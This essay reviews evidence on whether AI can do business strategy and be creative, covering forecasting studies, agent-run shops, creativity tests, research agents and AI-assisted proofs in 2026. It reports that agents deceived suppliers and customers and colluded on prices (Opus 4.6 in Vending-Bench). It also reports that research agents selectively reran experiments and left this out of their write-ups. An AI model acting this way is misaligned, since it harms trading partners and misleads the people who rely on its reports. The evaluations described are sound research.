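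Teppo Felin answered that there are far too many combinations to try, and most are useless, so something has to pick out the promising ones. In people, he argued, a theory does this. His objection works against blind search, but AlphaZero's network also picks out promising moves, and it learned to do so from the results of millions of games. Much of the disagreement is therefore about feedback. Csaszar accepts that machines will not learn strategy well until researchers find ways to measure good strategy. In one attempt, *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) benchmarked 34 language models on a business-school simulation in which a battery company must divide its money between existing products and a new technology. A simulation has a definite score, but only because its designers decided in advance which choices would succeed.

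Felin's best evidence is a 2025 study of venture capitalists by Bonelli. Those who adopted machine-learning tools chose more start-ups that resembled past successes. They became better at avoiding ordinary failures but less likely to back the unusual companies that produce the rare, enormous gains. Felin also cites a study by Gius, which found that start-ups did best when judges disagreed about them. This is a problem for any method that averages opinions. He also points to Ranke-4B, a set of models that researchers in Zurich trained only on texts from before a chosen date, such as 1913. According to Felin, these models repeat the dominant beliefs of their time and produce no new theories. But they have only about four billion weights, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems.

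The broadest version of the argument no longer holds for current AI. In 2024 Felin and Holweg wrote that language models do not reason, and cited Chollet's ARC puzzles as a test of whether a system can solve problems it has not memorized. Leading models have since solved nearly all of the first set, and they learn the games in ARC-AGI-3 by simple experimentation. OpenAI's agents also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, whose answer was not in any training data. Felin and Holweg had acknowledged in a footnote that future AI might reproduce the kinds of reasoning they considered human.

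Their narrower point about business has held up better. In a game or a proof, a bad idea does little harm and is soon recognized as bad. But the Wrights needed four years to test their idea, and an entrepreneur may need ten. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a 2026 paper by McBride, similarly argues that the mastery of common patterns that makes language models so capable becomes a weakness when the task is a strategic breakthrough.

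### Writing and judging business plans

Experiments with entrepreneurs and investors give a more direct comparison. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, used ten applications to a European start-up programme, five accepted and five rejected. They gave GPT-3.5 each entrepreneur's description of a problem and had it write the rest of the plan, including the product, the market and the way to reach customers. They also used a language model to correct spelling and grammar in the human plans, so that writing errors would not affect the ratings. Then 250 people with investment experience rated all ten plans, seeing either the human or the machine version of each without knowing which.

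The table shows how much higher or lower the raters scored the machine's versions. A standard deviation measures how widely ratings usually vary.

| Human plans in the comparison | Overall rating | Raters who would accept it | Stated likelihood of investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | +0.14 standard deviations | +5 points | +2.6 points |
| The five rejected plans | +0.29 standard deviations | +7 points | +5.9 points |
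| The five accepted plans | No difference | +3 points | −0.8 points |

GPT-3.5 therefore improved on weak plans and roughly matched good ones, and today's models are far more capable. But the entrepreneurs had already found the problem to solve, which Felin and several others consider the most important part of strategy. The raters also risked no money, and a company with a convincing plan can still fail.

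In a second study, a language model scored 138 plans from a start-up competition. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the average scores of the three to five investors who had judged each plan. Agreement among the investors was much lower, at about 0.25. If that figure measures how reliable one investor is, a single investor's scores should correlate at about 0.38 with the average of four others, so the model was closer to the panel's view than a typical member would have been. The model is therefore a good substitute for a judge, although this result doesn't show that the judges were right.

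*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared predictions by language models and people with real outcomes. It used 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a site where members of the public fund new products. The projects had launched after the models' training data ended, so the outcomes could not be in the data. Each model compared every project with every other, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more, for a total of 870 comparisons. The human forecasters were 346 managers recruited online and three investors with business degrees. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79 percent of the pairs in the right order. The best human forecaster got about 60 percent right, and guessing would give 50. Neither averaging many forecasts nor combining people with models beat the best model alone.

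The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the real one, but with only thirty projects, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.87. Several models scored above 0.60 and no person scored above 0.45, so luck probably does not explain the whole difference. This is good evidence that prediction from past data can work under real uncertainty, which Felin and Holweg doubted. It is weaker evidence about strategy as a whole, because choosing between existing projects is easier than inventing a new one.

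The introduction to a 2026 journal issue on the subject, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, makes a similar distinction. It describes four levels of strategic reasoning:

1. Forecasting what will happen if present trends continue.
2. Estimating the effect of a familiar action, such as spending more on advertising.
3. Working out what would happen after an action that the company has never tried.
4. Devising a new account of cause and effect that makes a new kind of business possible.

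The Kickstarter tournament mostly tests the first level of reasoning. According to the introduction, companies will hand decisions to AI where its performance is easiest to measure, regardless of the level of reasoning required. If so, AI could take over many business decisions before anyone knows whether it can reason at the fourth level.

### Advice to small businesses in Kenya

A good plan helps only if someone carries out the right parts of it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI advice changed the revenues and profits of real businesses. The five-month experiment gave a random half of 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya access to a GPT-4-based business adviser through WhatsApp.

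On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the journal version of the study, reports opposite effects in two groups of owners. Those whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10 percent worse because of the adviser, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. The evidence that the adviser affected the two groups differently is stronger than the evidence that it helped the second group.

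The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* identifies the owner's judgment as the deciding factor. The same suggestion could help one shop and hurt another. If a shop buys a product for $80 and sells it for $100, a 10 percent price cut halves its profit on each sale, so it has to sell twice as many to earn the same amount. A shop that buys the product for $50 has to sell only 25 percent more. A discount is a reasonable suggestion for either shop, but only someone who knows the costs can tell whether to follow it.

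In the business-plan experiment, by contrast, AI improved most on the weakest plans. The AI wrote a complete plan, and nobody had to carry it out. In Kenya, people had to choose from a list of plausible ideas, and those with the least judgment chose worst. Presenting the advice differently might help. In the debate that Chatterji and colleagues published, the sociologist James Evans describes experiments in which people who received a single confident recommendation became poor at telling true information from false. When they watched AI systems argue with each other instead, they judged better and felt that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

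### Businesses that AI agents run

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the start-up Andon Labs, put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and goods, compared with $844 for the one person who tried, but its worst run ended below $500. Some runs collapsed after a model got a delivery date wrong. In one, the model stopped trading and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The breakdowns had no clear connection with how full the model's context was, so a larger memory would not have prevented them.

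In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people filled the fridge. It did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15. It also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. At one point it claimed to be a person and promised to make deliveries in a blue blazer. The shop's worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800.

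In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models did much better, and weeks with a loss became rare. The arrangements around the models had also improved. The agent now had a customer database and better search tools, and it had to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. This cut the number of discounts by about 80 percent, but the second agent still approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. The agents also remained naive about law and people. They were ready to sign a contract for future deliveries of onions at a fixed price until an employee mentioned that American law forbids trading in onion futures. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*, who tested a similar shop, used forged company documents to persuade the agents to give goods away, and the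 shop lost more than $1,000.

Andon Labs also made its simulation harder, adding dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into about $5,500 over a simulated year, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 the following February. Both stayed on task for the whole year, which earlier models often failed to do. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Opus 4.6, instructed to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, promised refunds that it never paid, lied to suppliers about its other offers and agreed with competing machines to keep prices high. A human manager could go to prison for this, so the final balance alone is a poor measure of how well an agent runs a business.

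In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. Luna chose what to sell, arranged for people to decorate the shop and interviewed job applicants by telephone. People signed the lease, and Andon Labs remained the legal employer of the staff so that their pay did not depend on the agent's judgment alone. In all these trials, people also decided what kind of business to start, provided the money and accepted the legal responsibility, and no agent was asked to find an opportunity that everyone else had missed. Agents have therefore shown more ability at the daily work of a business than at entrepreneurship as a whole.

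Judging these shops also requires a fair human comparison. About a fifth of new American businesses close within a year and about half within five, so a single shop that loses money is weak evidence about whether AI can run one. One person playing a simulation for an afternoon is also a weak baseline.

### Firms and economies as the comparison

Most large businesses do not depend on one person's ability. Robin Hanson has long argued that this makes matching a single human a poor milestone for machines. Firms and economies already do things that no individual could do or even fully understand, so a machine as capable as one person adds only one more worker to a world of eight billion. In 1998 he pointed out that computers had made engineers far more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design problems had also become harder.

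Some people go further and argue that organizations are already a kind of superhuman intelligence that improves itself. Companies hire better managers, buy better tools and reorganize their research, and competition gives them a strong incentive to do so. They conclude that if self-improvement led to an intelligence explosion, companies should have gone through one long ago.

One weakness of the argument is that a company can improve its tools and procedures but can do little to improve its employees' brains, whereas AI developers can change almost everything about a model. Organizations are also not superhuman in every way. In 1999 Kasparov won a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who discussed the position and voted on each move. The crowd could consider many more ideas than he could, but none of its members could judge them as well. By Hanson's own figures,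 world output has doubled far faster in the industrial era than in the farming era, so organizations may already have taken part in a slow explosion.

The main reply to Hanson is that copies of AI could form organizations too. A company with 100 good engineers that wants 10,000 has to spend years finding and training them. Once a model can do an engineer's work, the company can start 9,900 copies in minutes if it has enough chips to run them. The copies would have the same skills from the first day, and none would leave for a competitor. AI could therefore go from matching one person to matching a large workforce very quickly. Solomonoff's model of an intelligence explosion relies on this kind of copying, since people in the model can buy artificial researchers.

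However, a workforce of copies does not automatically make a good firm. Firms benefit from members who know different things and have reasons to check one another, such as an accountant who gains nothing from a sale. Project Vend's chief executive ran on the same kind of model as the shopkeeper and was too generous in the same way. Different instructions, tools or models might provide some of the disagreement that copies lack. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows that very large groups of agents can pursue one aim. But people chose that aim, and a proof is much easier to check than a business decision.

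The best test would compare whole firms. Researchers could randomly assign AI or human leaders to ventures with equal capital and wait several years. They would need to compare total returns as well as the number of survivors. Suppose each group has 100 ventures that start with $1 million apiece. If 90 of the AI-led ventures return $1.5 million each and the rest return nothing, the total is $135 million. If only five of the human-led ventures succeed but return $40 million each, the total is $200 million. The AI-led ventures would succeed eighteen times as often but return less in total, as expected if Felin is right.

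## Creativity and discovery

Teppo Felin's doubt that machines can think of an unusual business is a recent form of an objection older than electronic computers. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She thought it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the rules of harmony in a form it could use, but in her view the originality would belong to whoever wrote the instructions.

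Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that people might not meet this standard either, since nobody can be certain that their original work did not grow from what their teachers taught them. To the weaker objection that a machine can never surprise us, he answered that machines surprised him all the time. If the surprise comes from the observer's mind and is no credit to the machine, as a critic might say, the same is true of a surprise from a person or a book. Turing thought the objection that machines cannot surprise us rests on the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. People have spent centuries working out good chess openings, for example, even though the rules fit on one page.

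Turing also proposed building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it, and he expected its teacher to know little about what happened inside it. Modern neural networks fit this description. DeepMind's engineers wrote AlphaZero's procedure for learning Go but not its strategies. Lovelace's premise is still true, because a computer only carries out instructions. However, people now know how to order a machine to learn things they cannot do themselves, so the premise no longer shows that the machine's ideas come from its programmers.

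### Three kinds of creativity

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the British philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. It may be new in history, or new only to the person who has it, as when a schoolchild works out a theorem that Euclid knew. Boden describes three ways of reaching such ideas, based on the notion of a conceptual space, the range of ideas that an accepted style of thinking allows.

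- Combining joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared the atom to a solar system.
- Exploring finds new possibilities inside an existing space. A composer who writes a new fugue explores a style without changing its rules.
- Transforming alters the space itself, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Euclid's geometry assumes that only one line through a given point can run parallel to another line. Nineteenth-century mathematicians dropped this assumption and found new geometries, which Einstein later needed for general relativity.

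Machines can clearly explore. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, which proposes and tests algorithms, on 67 mathematical problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched the best on another 36. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right field might have obtained any one of these results in a few months, so the range of fields that one system could cover was more striking than any single result. For reasons nobody understands, AlphaEvolve seemed to work better when the prompt included encouragement such as "You can do this".

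### Move 37

The best-known example of machine creativity comes from AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in March 2016. On move 37, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players normally make this move, called a shoulder hit, closer to the edge, because pressing from the fifth line lets the opponent secure a row of territory along the edge. AlphaGo's network trained on human games estimated the chance of a person choosing the move at about 1 in 10,000, but AlphaGo's search still favoured it. Some commentators thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and Lee later said the move had convinced him that the program was creative.

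Any of Boden's three kinds of creativity could describe AlphaGo's move. It was a combination because AlphaGo played a familiar move, the shoulder hit, in an unusual place. It was also legal, so AlphaGo was exploring the possibilities that the rules of Go allow. But professionals had learned which legal moves were worth considering, and this one broke their habits, so for them it changed the space of moves to consider.

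The answer therefore depends on whose space is meant. Later games provide some evidence that professionals changed theirs. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, players made previously unseen moves more often, and those moves were more likely to be good. However, rarity alone is a poor sign of machine creativity, since Lee won the fourth game with the help of a move that AlphaGo had also given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played.

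### Creativity tests

Psychologists have tests that give creativity a number, though they cover only part of it. The divergent association task asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, based on how people use the word in a large body of text. It takes the first seven valid nouns, which form 21 pairs, and calculates

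score = 100 × the average of (1 − cos θ) over the 21 pairs

where θ is the angle between the vectors of the two words. "Cat" and "dog" appear in similar sentences, so the angle between them is small and they add little to the score. In the alternative uses task, people list unusual uses for an ordinary object such as a brick, and judges or a program rate how original the answers are. Both tasks measure divergent thinking, which means producing many different ideas. Neither tests whether an idea would work.

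Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared several language models with 100,000 people in *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models*. On the word task, GPT-4 scored higher than the average person. But the more creative half of the people averaged higher than any of the models, and the top tenth averaged higher still. These last comparisons slightly overstate people's advantage, because the researchers used the same scores to pick out the most creative people, some of whom scored high partly by luck.

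Results on the alternative uses task are similar. In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models Peaked?* (2025), Jennifer Haase and colleagues tested 14 models, which did better than the average person, but only 0.28 percent of the models' answers reached the level of the top 10 percent of human answers. The newest models may do better, but a higher score would be weak evidence of creativity, because a simple program could beat everyone on the word task by searching a dictionary for the seven nouns with the greatest distances between them.

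Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also found that GPT-4 reused words across its lists, which an average score does not show. When they gave it the word task repeatedly, about 70 percent of its lists contained "microscope". The most common word in the human lists, "car", appeared in 1.4 percent of them.

### Better ideas that are more alike

This repetition matters when many people use the same model. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, asked about 300 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Another 600 people then judged the stories. They rated stories by writers who could get up to five ideas about 8 percent more novel and 9 percent more useful than stories written alone, where "useful" meant suitable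 for readers and worth developing for publication. Writers who had scored low on the divergent association task gained the most and caught up with the high scorers. But stories by people who had received AI ideas were more similar to one another.

Each writer was therefore right to use the AI, though the group lost variety. That loss is serious when only the best idea counts, as in much of science. Suppose 20 researchers each pursue a different idea with a 5 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent. If an AI leads them all to pursue the same idea, which has a 10 percent chance, each researcher's chance doubles but the group's falls to 10 percent.

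Later experiments mostly had similar results. Lennart Meincke and colleagues, in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), looked at ideas for a toy made from a brick and a fan. Nine people who had used ChatGPT chose the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle", independently of one another. Switching to another company's model may not help much. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and nearly all the answers compared time to a river or a weaver.

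Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues gave more than 800 people the alternative uses task and showed them ideas from other participants, sometimes mixed with AI ideas. In contrast to the other results, a large share of AI ideas made the group's answers more diverse, though no more creative. This may be because participants saw a varied selection of AI ideas instead of each asking the AI for help. The loss of variety seems to depend partly on how people use a model.

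### Research ideas before and after the work

A research idea is a harder test of creativity than a story because people can find out whether it works. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024) recruited 49 experts in language processing to write one idea each and used a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate others. An AI rewrote all the proposals in the same style so that reviewers could not easily tell who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, 79 expert reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. Most of the experts had thought of their idea on the spot, so the study did not compare the AI's ideas with the experts' best. The AI's ideas were also repetitive, and only about 200 of the 4,000 it generated on each topic were not duplicates.

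In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out ideas from both the AI and humans. Each researcher received an idea at random, spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas had come from then judged the results. Compared with the scores given to the original proposals, scores for the AI's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the human ideas ended up ahead on several measures. The AI had been better at writing proposals that sounded original than at finding ideas that held up when tested. Reviewers had overestimated its ideas at the proposal stage, so studies that evaluate only proposals may overestimate AI ideas too.

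### Agents that do the whole project

People did the research in those studies, but in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do it. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for computing, and internet access. It could not look up the answers because nobody had published them. The people who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference.

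| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both papers' overall scores meant a clear rejection. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and they proposed lines of research much like those of the human authors. No criterion scored higher than originality on either paper. But the agents lacked judgment about what to do with their ideas. They tested hypotheses on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, then presented the negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents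 added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own way of answering the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and found nearly all the same failures.

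Two months later, Epoch AI published a test that does not depend on a reviewer's taste. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model after the first stage of training. The target was the improvement from a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access.

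On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older techniques. Its method also slowed training, so with equal training time it achieved only 15 percent. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. Training results vary by chance, so the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the typical run, even if the new method does nothing. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up.

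The human method was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier two models by partly rebuilding that method without acknowledgment, but it still fell short of the original. Both coming up with ideas and carrying them out are therefore difficult for these models. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that recent models score much better than models from a year ago would have.

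This human standard is demanding because Epoch chose a paper whose method worked. Many capable researchers would also fail to match it with the same resources. Epoch would have to give human experts the same task to show that machines are less inventive than people. The misleading write-ups are a problem regardless of how people would score, since someone has to check every result before using it.

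### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics went very differently in 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a formula that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss gives about 78,627, which is 129 too many. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error for primes up to a number x never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is a million. An equivalent statement is that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line.

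In the summer, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude, drawing on decades of human work, had raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which sets a weaker limit on the error. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

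He released it as 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several other programs checked the proof, and two of them come with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

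Alpöge's letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives an unusually clear account of who did what. The work started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method bounds the number of solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each of N solutions is a zero repeated at least m times, N is at most d/m. Mathematicians use derivatives to find repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative.

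Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he found the right setting to try them on the real one. There, he and Claude replaced Stepanov's repeats with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude then proposed using a chain of about √X steps for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

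The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a newspaper report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* The comparison implies that Alpöge set the direction, which the letter supports. But it understates Claude's contribution, because the length of the chain was a mathematical idea and not just fast work.

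### What kind of creativity the proofs show

As Alpöge describes it, the Riemann proof is a combination in Boden's sense, because it joins Stepanov's argument to tools from another part of mathematics. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Terence Tao said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. In October he still thought a proof was beyond current AI and suggested 2050 as a possible date. His description of what a proof would require may turn out to be right, although the date he suggested was wrong.

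The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks Claude mostly explored. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he maps the fields of mathematics that several proofs draw on. He reports that Claude's proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's search through chess moves. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that software produced the map. The comparison with Deep Blue also understates the difficulty of finding a proof. A program can list the few dozen legal moves in a chess position, but nobody can list all the ideas that might help with a proof.

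In OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating recognized "a lot of things that people had toyed with" but had never managed to put together. His first impression of the proof of the full hypothesis was that it was completely different (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*). Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the full proof may be mathematics' Move 37. The comparison is good partly because it was hard to say which kind of creativity Move 37 showed. The proof will count as a transformation only if it changes how mathematicians think about other problems, and after a few weeks it is too soon to tell.

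Two other proofs from the autumn have a clearer division of labour. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another famous prize problem. The other half, about the least energy a particle in the theory can have, was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), but complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it. Because the proof extends a line of work that people had begun, it is closest to exploration.

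In early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. It implies that, for most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The company's system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. People had supplied the question in terms they already understood, and the system searched for an answer. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that experts have gone through the proof and understood it, so they are well placed to judge whether it contains a new concept or a clever use of old ones.

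People can still reach such results without AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, a colleague announced that Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis of more than 900 pages. He had worked on it alone for almost twelve years, without AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, called it credible and without major gaps, although Masullo says it is far from ready. His approach is completely different, so mathematicians may soon be able to compare a human proof and a mostly machine-made proof of the same problem.

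These successes are surprising given the failures in AI research, but the tests differed in several ways. A proof checker can check each step of a proof, while no program could check whether an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues' agents was worth doing. Mathematicians had already chosen the problems and knew that the answers would matter. Alpöge also steered Claude for months, and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, whereas the research agents worked alone for six days on a few thousand dollars. Nobody knows how much of the gap each difference explains. The difference in checking matters most for machines that improve themselves, because programs can score only some AI research.

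### Whether creativity requires intention

Ted Chiang's objection to machine creativity would still apply if the results improved. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, a 2024 essay for the *New Yorker*, he argues that art comes from making many choices. Writing a story of 10,000 words takes something like 10,000 choices, while typing a prompt of 100 words takes about 100, and the program must fill in the rest by averaging or imitating other writers' choices. Chiang also argues that using language means intending to communicate, as a friend does even in an unoriginal greeting, which matters because the friend means it, and that a language model has no such intention.

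Chiang allows that a person can use a program to make art by putting in enough effort. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images to arrive at the 20 he exhibited. By the same reasoning, Alpöge made many choices in his months of work with Claude. But Claude's choice of √X was neither an average nor an imitation of earlier proofs, since nobody had written such a proof. The idea that a program can only fill gaps with the average of what people have done does not explain that choice.

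Intention matters more in art than in discovery. If a reader values a poem as a message from another person, learning that a machine wrote it removes some of that value. A theorem is equally true whoever proves it and whatever they meant by it. Evolution has no intentions, but it produced wings and eyes, which are new, surprising and valuable. People who agree with Chiang can refuse to call such things creative, but they would still have to accept that a machine without intentions can make discoveries.

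### Proof and understanding

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September 2026 (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. Solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding it, which is the real aim. People value hard problems because trying to solve them usually leads to new ideas, and a company that wants only the answer may skip those ideas.

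Klainerman illustrates the difference with fifth-degree equations. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve them. Évariste Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries among their solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's idea spread throughout mathematics and into physics. Klainerman also asks what score a machine could maximize to discover calculus or evolution. He argues that training needs a measure of success, and that nobody has one for a concept that does not exist yet.

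The Riemann proof at first looked like an extreme case of what the medallists feared. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), James Maynard, a 2022 Fields medallist, found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI and noted that no human yet fully understood it. Conrad thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

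However, understanding can come later. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked that proof, and one of them called its implications "staggering". *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has cut the full proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000, though a shorter proof can still be hard to understand. In 1976 a computer also helped to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map, by checking nearly 2,000 cases, and mathematicians are still looking for a proof that explains why.

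Klainerman's question about scores is harder to answer. One possible reply is that a useful concept makes later proofs shorter, which a program can measure. A machine could keep the definitions that help with many problems and discard the others, as AlphaZero kept the moves that won. In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year, predicted that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman called the prediction irresponsible. He wrote before the Riemann proof, but his distinction still holds, because proving a conjecture from 1859 is a different task from proposing one that will occupy mathematicians for the next 167 years.
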